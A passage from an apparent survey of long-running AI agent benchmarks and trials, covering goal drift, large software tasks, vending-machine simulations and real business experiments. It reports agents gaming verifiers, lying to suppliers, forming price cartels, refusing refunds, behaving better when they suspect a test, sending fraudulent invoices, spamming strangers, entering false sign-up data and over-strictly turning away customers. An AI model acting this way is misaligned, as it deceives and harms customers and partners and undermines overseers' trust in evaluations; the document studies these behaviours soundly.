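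Shortening the history can also hurt performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, doubling the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when models had their full history and by about half when they had a shortened one. The paper attributes the decline to the number of steps, not the length of the history. But shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-total task, performance improved, because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past.

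Length by itself now seems to be a minor cause of worse later stages for the best models, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on SWE-Bench Pro when they worked through the tasks in one long session as when they did them separately.

### Losing the goal

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal "goal drift". *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions to either maximize profits or minimize carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed it toward the other goal. The drift score is how far this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

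All four models drifted from their goals. When the goal was profit and the instructions were ordinary, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift substantially, and with them Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. All held to the goal for 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Across all the fund experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Goal drift in recent models therefore seems to be partly another effect of a misleading history.

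Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents can change goals when they should. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, the researchers edited the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. This matters for projects whose requirements change, although a client would normally announce a change instead of silently rewriting the brief.

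Coding agents show a similar weakness. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents that increasingly broke their instructions when comments in their environment appealed to values such as security or privacy. This pressure had a clear effect in every model, but additional steps had a much less consistent effect. These experiments provide little evidence about how often agents lose sight of a goal without such pressure.

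### Failing to check the work

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The agents could run the original program to see how it behaved, but they could not see the tests used for grading. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool named atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task finished when its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests.

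The researchers then added a short instruction to try all of the original program's functions before writing any code, and to check each recorded result before finishing. The score rose to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the instruction and worked for longer before stopping. Failing to check was therefore a cause of poor results on this task, and newer models have partly overcome it.

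Checking works well here because the original program supplies the right answers. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals, the results were mixed. Some models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking, and others filled their context windows sooner.

### Which remedies work?

The remedies with measured effects vary widely in how well they work and how closely the tests resemble real projects.

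| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Result without it | Result with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the agent's earlier fixes with correct ones | ChainSWE, seven models | 36.5% of bugs fixed | 58.9% |
| Tell the agent to check against the original program | atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% of hidden tests passed | 75% |
| Selectively clear the conversation | Difficult coding questions revealed in pieces | 15.8% solved | 64.4% |
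| Keep a record of goals and unfinished requirements | 40 computer-use tasks | 44.0% partial credit | 55.9% |
| Train the model to avoid invalid actions | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% success | 41.2% |

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports the large gain from clearing the conversation. The gain depends on the user's messages containing everything the model needs. In a test where agents used tools to look things up and make changes, no method of clearing the conversation did better than keeping all of it. Removing all of the agent's turns reduced success to zero because those turns contained the results from its tools.

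Lyu and colleagues compared one continuing session with a series of new sessions that inherited the same code, using three long, hard coding tasks and two generations of models. The new sessions made faster early progress in every comparison, but finished clearly ahead in only one. Starting a new session seems to help a stuck agent make progress more reliably than it improves the final program.

An agent that starts a new session needs a record of what it was doing. The record in the table comes from *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026). In that paper, full completions rose only from seven tasks to nine (17.5% to 22.5%) with the record, so the gain in partial credit is more informative. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes using the same idea with agents that ran for tens of hours. The agents became idle after a few hours, even though their software summarized old conversation. The researchers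 restarted the session every hour and told the agent to update its notes five minutes beforehand. This helped, but the researchers did not run a controlled comparison.

Summaries can also leave out a constraint that the agent still needs. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software tasks, runs that used context compaction did worse than runs that didn't. Peng and colleagues note that this doesn't show that compaction caused the failures, because runs that are already going badly may be more likely to need it.

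The training result in the table comes from Wang, An and colleagues, who rewarded models for making valid tool calls as well as for finishing the task. Error text made up 2.8% of the history, compared with 8.7% for a model trained only on whether it finished. Success also rose, though better choices of action may account for part of that gain.

Replacing bad code with correct code has one of the largest effects, but it requires somebody who already has the correct code. Rollback, in which the agent returns to an earlier saved state, is more practical. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore the earlier state but let the agent keep lessons from the failed attempt. They report better average results on three benchmarks. The agent must notice that something is wrong and choose a saved state from before the mistake. Rollback also can't undo some actions,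 such as sending an email that a client has already read.

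## Benchmarks that ask for a complete piece of software

An evaluator can also assign one large project, let the agent work alone for hours or days, and test what it hands in. The agent has to deal with its own bad code and a growing history, and decide when the work is finished. Most of these assignments count as isolated tasks despite their size.

### What the agent receives and what it must deliver

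*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve rewriting or reproducing existing software, such as porting Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers, from one programming language to another. Five involve cloning a product such as Slack or Excel. The other seven are machine learning and optimization problems.

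The agent receives a description of the finished product, a prepared environment and, for most tasks, some tests that it can run while it works. It has 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task. The evaluator then runs stricter hidden tests on the finished software. For the Slack clone, these include 129 tests of the interface that other programs use and 3 tests of recovery from crashes. Another agent also operates the product through the screen, as a user would, and grades it. The clone's score is the lower of the two results, so it fails if the user interface is broken, even if the server works perfectly.

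In June 2026, Desai and colleagues reported results for 13 combinations of model and scaffold. They ran each one five times on every task, for 1,300 runs in total. Runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, counting the text that the model rereads at each step. Every combination, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, solved fewer than 30% of the tasks (pass@1).

Long runs also give agents time to look for ways around the tests. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and they closed the ones it found. Agents still tried to exploit the environment or the verifier in 13.8% of the runs (about 180). The researchers separately tracked which exploits got past the verifier.

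A written description of a large product usually leaves something out, and a hidden test may check for it. *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and published in June 2026, avoids this problem by using an existing program as the specification. The agent gets the documentation and some of the tests, and it can run the original program as often as it likes, but it can't read the code or use the internet. It must write its own version that produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

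On MirrorCode's current leaderboard, each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best score around the time of release was 56%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Every model failed on the most complex programs. MirrorCode's creators estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% (quoted in Clark, 2026).

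Most of the programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs without showing signs of it, and failed on some where they did show signs. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the successes, but it may have helped with some.

Large assignments at work more often start from existing code. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) contains 115 upgrades from 17 open-source projects. The agent gets one release and a list of the features that the next release introduced (typically five), and has two hours to add them. The maintainers' version of an upgrade changes a median of about 3,700 lines in 51 files. Each feature has its own tests, and an upgrade counts as resolved only if the agent completes every feature. Unlike in SWE-Chain, each upgrade starts from the maintainers' code.

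Claude Opus 4.7 did best, resolving 39.1% of the upgrades in the May 2026 study. Xu and colleagues point out that the systems they tested score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Time limits and early stopping

Two hours is short for an upgrade that may have taken a team months. A tight limit makes it hard to distinguish an agent that can't do the work from one that does it too slowly.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks. In many of these, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken project, such as a program for detecting floods in satellite images. Others involve reproducing experiments or playing long games. Agents earn points for parts of each task, which add up to a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.95 counts as a pass. In the October 2026 version, the best of 17 models was Grok 4.5, which passed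 13 tasks (28.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. Each model attempted each task once, so a gap of one or two tasks is little evidence that one model is better than another.

The researchers classified 660 failed runs by how they ended. In 79%, the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit ran out. These runs were generally far from finished, with average scores of 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at budgeting their time over a long task. That may be true, but the researchers tested only one time limit, and they had adjusted the tasks until the tasks were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within that limit. Their results therefore don't show whether the agents planned badly or the tasks were too long for the time allowed.

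Epoch AI complains that many evaluators spend only $1 to $10 on tasks that would take a person weeks. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cost about $11 on average. One run on MirrorCode lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, far less than months of an engineer's salary. A company choosing between the two would probably let the agent keep running, so scores under short limits may understate what the company could get for its money. More time isn't always enough, though, since no model solved MirrorCode's most complex programs.

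Time limits also can't explain the 124 failed runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench in which the agent stopped by itself. In 14 of these, it had already scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these "false finishes" and attribute them to overconfidence and weak checking. On one law task, however, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. All seven might have been overconfident at the same point, but the instructions might also have left out something that the hidden tests check.

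Other evidence also suggests that agents check their work too little. Desai and colleagues list poor self-checking, early stopping and declaring a task impossible among the common causes of failure on SWE-Marathon. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had models build web applications. Models that tested their own work more during the build tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. Stronger models may both test more and write better code, so the correlation doesn't show how much a weak model would gain by testing more.

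None of the 71 SWE-Marathon runs that used context compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without it. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But compaction may not have caused the failures, because runs that were already failing may have been more likely to use it.

### Products that grow request by request

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to a continuing project. It comes from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, and Replit also uses it to choose models for its platform.

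The agent builds 17 web products modeled on widely used software. It receives the specification gradually, through 241 feature requests (about 14 per product), so it keeps adding to code that it wrote for earlier requests. Grading happens only after a product is finished, when another agent opens it in a browser and works through a set of test plans as a user would. There are 544 plans in total, and a build passes only if it passes every plan for that product.

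Catasta tested nine models in the November 2026 study. The three strongest passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) delivered a fully working product.

The 98% and 65% figures are compatible because a product has 32 test plans on average. If a model passed each plan 98% of the time and the plans failed independently, it would pass all of them in 0.98³² of its builds, or about 52%. The best result was higher than that, so failures seem to cluster, with several in a few builds and none in more of the others. This could happen if, for example, a single fault in a shopping cart made every plan that involves a purchase fail.

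The 98% and the 65% are both maxima, and they may belong to different models. The model that reached 65% passed at most 98% of the plans, which if anything strengthens the case that its failures cluster. If it passed only 97%, the prediction would drop to 38%. But the model that passed 98% may have completed far fewer than 65% of its builds, so its failures might not cluster.

Products also differ in size. If half of them had 16 plans and half had 48, the prediction would be 55% instead of 52%, because it would rise more for the small products than it would fall for the large ones. Only a very uneven split would raise it to 65%.

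The number of times each model built each product matters more. If each model built each product once, 65% would be 11 of the 17 products and 52% would be about nine. A difference of two could easily be luck.

### Clustering in software upgrades

RoadmapBench gives firmer evidence of clustering, because Xu and colleagues report both scores for every model. The table shows the share of targets each agent completed, weighted toward complex ones, and the share of upgrades in which it completed every target. The last column gives the second share we would expect for upgrades with five targets if targets failed independently.

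| Model | Targets completed | Upgrades fully completed | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 39% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 21% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 18% | 3% |

All five models completed far more upgrades than predicted. Variation in the number of targets per upgrade, from 3 to 12, can't explain the gap, because the prediction for GPT-5.4 would be 12% even if every upgrade had only three targets. The most likely reason is that upgrades differ in difficulty, so the completed targets are concentrated in the easier ones.

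One of Xu and colleagues' main conclusions is that agents routinely complete several targets and then stall where the parts have to work together. This is plausible, but the totals neither confirm it nor rule it out. Claude Opus 4.7 earned about half of the available credit on the upgrades it failed, but an agent that found half of the features too hard and had no particular trouble joining them would earn about the same. If joining the parts were the main obstacle, agents should complete whole upgrades less often than their scores on single targets predict, but they complete them more often. Differences in difficulty could be hiding the effect.

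### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Claude Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI describes the task as solved and mentions the failed test in a footnote. But MirrorCode's own rule requires every test to pass and gives no partial credit, so these versions count as failures.

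An evaluator who wants to record the difference can give partial credit. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the task's designer divides it into K subtasks. A program gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the score for the task is a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights w are normally equal, though the designer can give the final goal more weight. An agent that completes two of four equally weighted subtasks, gets 0.6 on the third and fails the fourth scores 0.65. RoadmapBench uses the same formula, except that each target scores either 0 or 1.

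Of the 782 runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95 and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 were in between, and all-or-nothing scoring would give them the same score as the 241 that achieved almost nothing. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored 0.94 on one.

The two methods can also rank agents differently. On RoadmapBench, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly the same share of targets, but GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the upgrades and DeepSeek 18%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 13 points apart on targets but only three points apart on whole upgrades, a gap that is within the noise because each upgrade was run only once. Across the models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, pass rate and average score had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the two methods mostly agree, but the choice between two similar models could depend on which method is used.

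Using a pass threshold falls between these methods, and the results depend on where the threshold is set. If Li and colleagues required a perfect score instead of 0.95, Grok 4.5 would pass nine tasks instead of 13, and ten of the 17 models would pass none.

The current version of Vibe Code Bench shows how changing the pass threshold affects scores for finished software. A model receives a description of a web application, less than a page long, and has up to five hours to build it. A browser agent then runs 20 to 60 multi-step tests, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Until November 2026, a test counted as passed if 90% of its steps succeeded. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) raised this to 100% and graded the same applications again, and every model's score fell. Vals AI also added a second judge to throw out false failures, which should raise scores, so the stricter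 threshold alone probably lowered them by more than the net fall.

Claude Fable 5.2 led under the new rule on December 3, 2026, with 83.5%. The best model in the March paper scored 61.8% under the old rule. The real improvement over those nine months is therefore probably larger than the 22-point difference.

All-or-nothing scoring can make progress look much more sudden. Catasta reports that across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on eight of the products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Suppose each product has 32 test plans, which fail independently. A model that gets 3% of its builds fully working would then pass about 90% of the plans, and one that gets 53% would pass about 98%, so a gain of 50 percentage points in working builds would correspond to a gain of about eight in plans passed. (If failures cluster, the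 pass rates for single plans would be somewhat lower.) In this example, the chance of failing a plan falls to about a fifth of what it was, which is a big improvement but not a new ability.

All-or-nothing scores barely change as weak agents improve. *NL2Repo-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark in which agents write a whole Python library from a description, is typical of the earlier results. The strongest agents passed about 40% of the tests on average but rarely produced a completely correct library. Their average could have risen to 70% without much change in the number of perfect libraries. The same is true of the open-weight models on ViBench 2.0. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of 32 independent plans would deliver a fully working product about once in 180 builds, so it is hard to tell from a score of zero how far behind a model is.

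With partial credit, by contrast, a score of 98% leaves later models almost no room to show improvement, even if they halve the remaining faults. The score also depends on choices unrelated to the agent, such as how many easy tests the designer includes. All-or-nothing scoring avoids that problem but needs a very accurate grader. If a grader wrongly failed one plan in a hundred, it would reject more than a quarter of flawless products with 32 plans. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first version of the benchmark, the browser agent agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps, which is good but leaves some room for this kind of error.

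Which score is more useful depends on who has to deal with the remaining faults. If a single model had both of the top figures on ViBench 2.0, its faulty builds would fail only about two of their 32 plans on average. Someone who uses Replit because they can't write code may have no way to repair those two functions except to ask the agent again, so the all-or-nothing score is more useful to them. A software company could have an engineer fix them, so a nearly finished product might be worth almost as much to it as a finished one. The share of tests passed is still a poor guide to the remaining work, because one failed test may need a single corrected line and another a new database design.

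## Agents left in charge of a business or a continuing project

Running a shop is continuing work that an evaluator cannot grade once, like a finished piece of software, because each day brings new customers and leaves less stock on the shelves. Researchers have tested agents on this kind of work by putting them in charge of simulated and real businesses, and by leaving teams of agents to develop software unsupervised.

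### How Vending-Bench works

The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how well AI agents run businesses. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, put an agent in charge of one vending machine. Each part of the job is easy, and the difficulty lies in keeping it up for months. A run of the original version goes like this:

1. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine.
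2. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. Overnight, GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about the real companies.
3. To order, the agent emails a list of products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage room a few days later, and it gets an email when they arrive.
4. The agent tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
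5. Once a day, the simulation works out sales. GPT-4o has given each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The simulation adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, then adds random noise.
6. Each action uses between 5 minutes and 5 hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next day.

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to save anything it may need later to a scratchpad or one of two databases. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for 10 days in a row. The agent's score is its net worth, which is its cash (including any still in the machine) plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

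### The breakdowns of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and o3-mini with $907. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours without preparation and finished with $844, ahead of the other seven models.

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. That was still more than the average for four other models, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day.

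Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that its goods had arrived on the morning of the expected day, though they came later. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often treated it as a disaster. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing its actions without calling the tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Other runs failed after the agent forgot what it had ordered.

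Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and a full context window. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.17. This makes the growing length of the context an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, since old information keeps dropping out of the window long after it fills.

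### Higher scores under harder rules

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers overcharge or try to replace an offer with a worse one. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agents get better tools for notes and reminders.

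Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on September 24, gives these results:

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
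| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with just over $8,000, so the top score nearly doubled in about seven months. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the collapses of 2025. They also pay less for stock, by haggling or finding better suppliers. Vending-Bench 2 therefore probably measures business skill more than the ability to stay on task, at least among the leading models.

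Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result. The estimate comes from a calculation (about $206 a day for 302 days), and it would be more convincing if a person had come close to earning that much.

Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Vibe Code Bench, came only 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier closed, the model suspected a trap. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Suspicion may therefore have contributed as much to its low rank as a lack of ability.

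### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in September, averaging $10,530. The other two averaged about $8,000.

Some agents used the emails to fix prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Opus 4.6 congratulating itself after the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Agents sometimes broke their agreements. Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a summer game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

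Andon Labs counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda. It was paying $1.35, and had asked for a discount to $1.00 but been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

The instructions encourage some of this behavior by telling the agent that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest balance and told no lies, is a strong counterexample to the idea that honesty reduces earnings.

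Good behavior in a simulation may not carry over to real work if the model detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

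### Comparing agents with a simple rule

A balance of $15,000 is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent but unimaginative manager would have made. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. Its agents start with 40,000 yuan and run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, deliveries take three days, food expires, and each restocking visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based the simulated demand on sales records from 99 real machines, but chose customers' price sensitivity themselves.

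The agents compete with a fixed program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and tries out price changes. The program ended with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3) averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. All 15 runs made a profit, so without this comparison, all five models would have seemed to manage the business well.

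Some agents repeated earlier mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to place more units of a product than the warehouse held. It corrected itself, but made the same four impossible requests on day 168. Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including 80 more units of an item that wasn't selling, even though it already had 2,158 of them. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth was lower near the end than near the beginning. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents became worse managers, because the season and their stock had also changed.

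### Real shops and real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude the same job in the physical world. Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

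In the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer Claude models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added another agent as chief executive. The business lost money in far fewer weeks. Anthropic credited this more to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the chief executive. A similar pair of agents did badly in a trial with Wall Street Journal journalists that December. Futurism reported that the shopkeeping agent was given $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

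Andon Labs also ran vending machines of its own. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent offered customers store credit on terms that amounted to a very bad loan for the business.

In 2026 Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to run it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) and mentions an event that Mona ran at a loss to gain exposure. Sales alone are weak evidence that a café is viable, since it also has to pay for rent, staff and ingredients.

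Agents that have to find their own customers have done worse. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. It improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

The company then gave seven agents $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue, about $360 spent on purchases and about $2,800 spent on running the models. After email providers blocked its messages, an agent using Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Another agent, using Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Nearly all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours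 straight.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money between November 30 and early December.

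| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

An agent that did nothing would have beaten every model in the table, even though the losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. It also turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor, because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly.

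Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily, mainly funeral programs and permit reports for builders. One of its five businesses accounted for half of its total loss. The same model had been timid in Vending-Bench 2 a few weeks earlier, so neither its rank there nor its result here is a good guide to how it would run a real shop for a year. Three days is also very short for a new business, which has to pay for advertising before it has regular customers.

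The trial also shows why evaluators should report requests for human help alongside profit. Astra filed 21 such requests and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon worked more independently, but it twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms.

### Software projects without supervision

In Lyu, Xiao and colleagues' *TheBotCompany* (2026), teams of agents developed four programs from scratch. A person wrote a brief of 20 to 80 words for each project and gave no further instructions. One manager agent planned each milestone, another hired worker agents to build it, and a third checked the result and could reject it. The code, notes and list of open issues carried over from one milestone to the next.

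| Project | Hours | Milestones | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 49.1 | 12 | $527 |
| Database engine | 2.6 | 4 | $33 |
| Compiler for LaTeX documents | 62.9 | 95 | $700 |
| Python interpreter | 27.8 | 53 | $261 |

The researchers report that every project reached its main goal, but the agents themselves decided when they had succeeded. The brief for the LaTeX compiler was to produce PDF files identical to those of existing compilers. The planning agent judged this impossible and aimed for visual similarity instead. It ended the project at an average similarity of 99.21%, after nine approaches to closing the remaining gap failed. This decision may have been sensible, but a client who needed identical files would not have received them.

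In the same project, notes did not prevent a repeated mistake. The agents had recorded that a certain layout change to paragraphs made the output worse. At milestone 92, the planner tried the change on section headings, reasoning that headings were a different case. Similarity fell, and the agents reversed the change. Three milestones later, they tried it on headings again with a different setting, and similarity fell again.

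The cost per milestone didn't rise as the code grew. This would be good evidence that the agents could cope with their own accumulated code if we knew the milestones had stayed the same size, but the planner chose their size and could have made later ones smaller.

Lyu and colleagues ran each project once and had no comparison group, such as a single agent with the same brief and budget. Their results show that such a team can keep working for two or three days without getting stuck, but not whether the managers and checks helped or how often another attempt would go as well.

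Lyu and colleagues compared the team with a single agent on five benchmark problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. The team averaged 53.2 points out of 80 and the single agent 43.6. The whole gap comes from one problem, on which the team scored 48 and the single agent zero. Both averaged 54.5 on the other four. The researchers attribute the gap to coordination between agents. Longer attempts don't explain it, because the team generated about a quarter less text per attempt than the single agent on that problem. But the comparison rests on single runs, so the gap could be due to luck.

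### How close these tests come to continuous responsibility

Vending-Bench 2 nominally meets nearly every condition for continuous responsibility. Money, stock and promises carry over, circumstances change, and nobody repairs the agent's mistakes. However, its stages depend on each other only loosely. A bad order costs money, but the next order can still be good. The stages of TheBotCompany's projects depend on each other more tightly, but the projects' requirements never changed.

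Profit is also a noisy measure of management. In AutoVend, Kimi K3's final assets varied by almost half their average across three runs, even though every run started from the same random seed. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, with margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181. More runs would narrow these margins, but a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so going from five runs to twenty would cost about $12,000 for that one model and only halve its margin. Real businesses are even harder to repeat because each one operates in a different market.

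Simulated people also make some bad habits profitable. A supplier played by a language model may accept an invented quote that a real wholesaler would question. Andon Labs lists price, season and weather among the factors that affect sales, but not how the machine's owner treated earlier customers. If reputation has no effect, an agent can refuse a refund and keep the money without losing later sales. A high balance could then come from conduct that would lose a real shop its customers or get it sued.

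The agent in Vending-Bench 2 can also plan around the known end of the year and the rule that unsold stock adds nothing to its score. The best plan is to stop ordering in the last weeks and leave the machine nearly empty, which no owner would want from a manager who is staying on.

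## How finished projects are graded, and where grading fails

What a score means depends on the verifier, which is the set of tests, program, model or person that decides whether the work succeeded. If an agent runs a shop and is graded on its bank balance, for example, the grade won't show whether it left the shelves empty. Graders of finished software also miss some problems.

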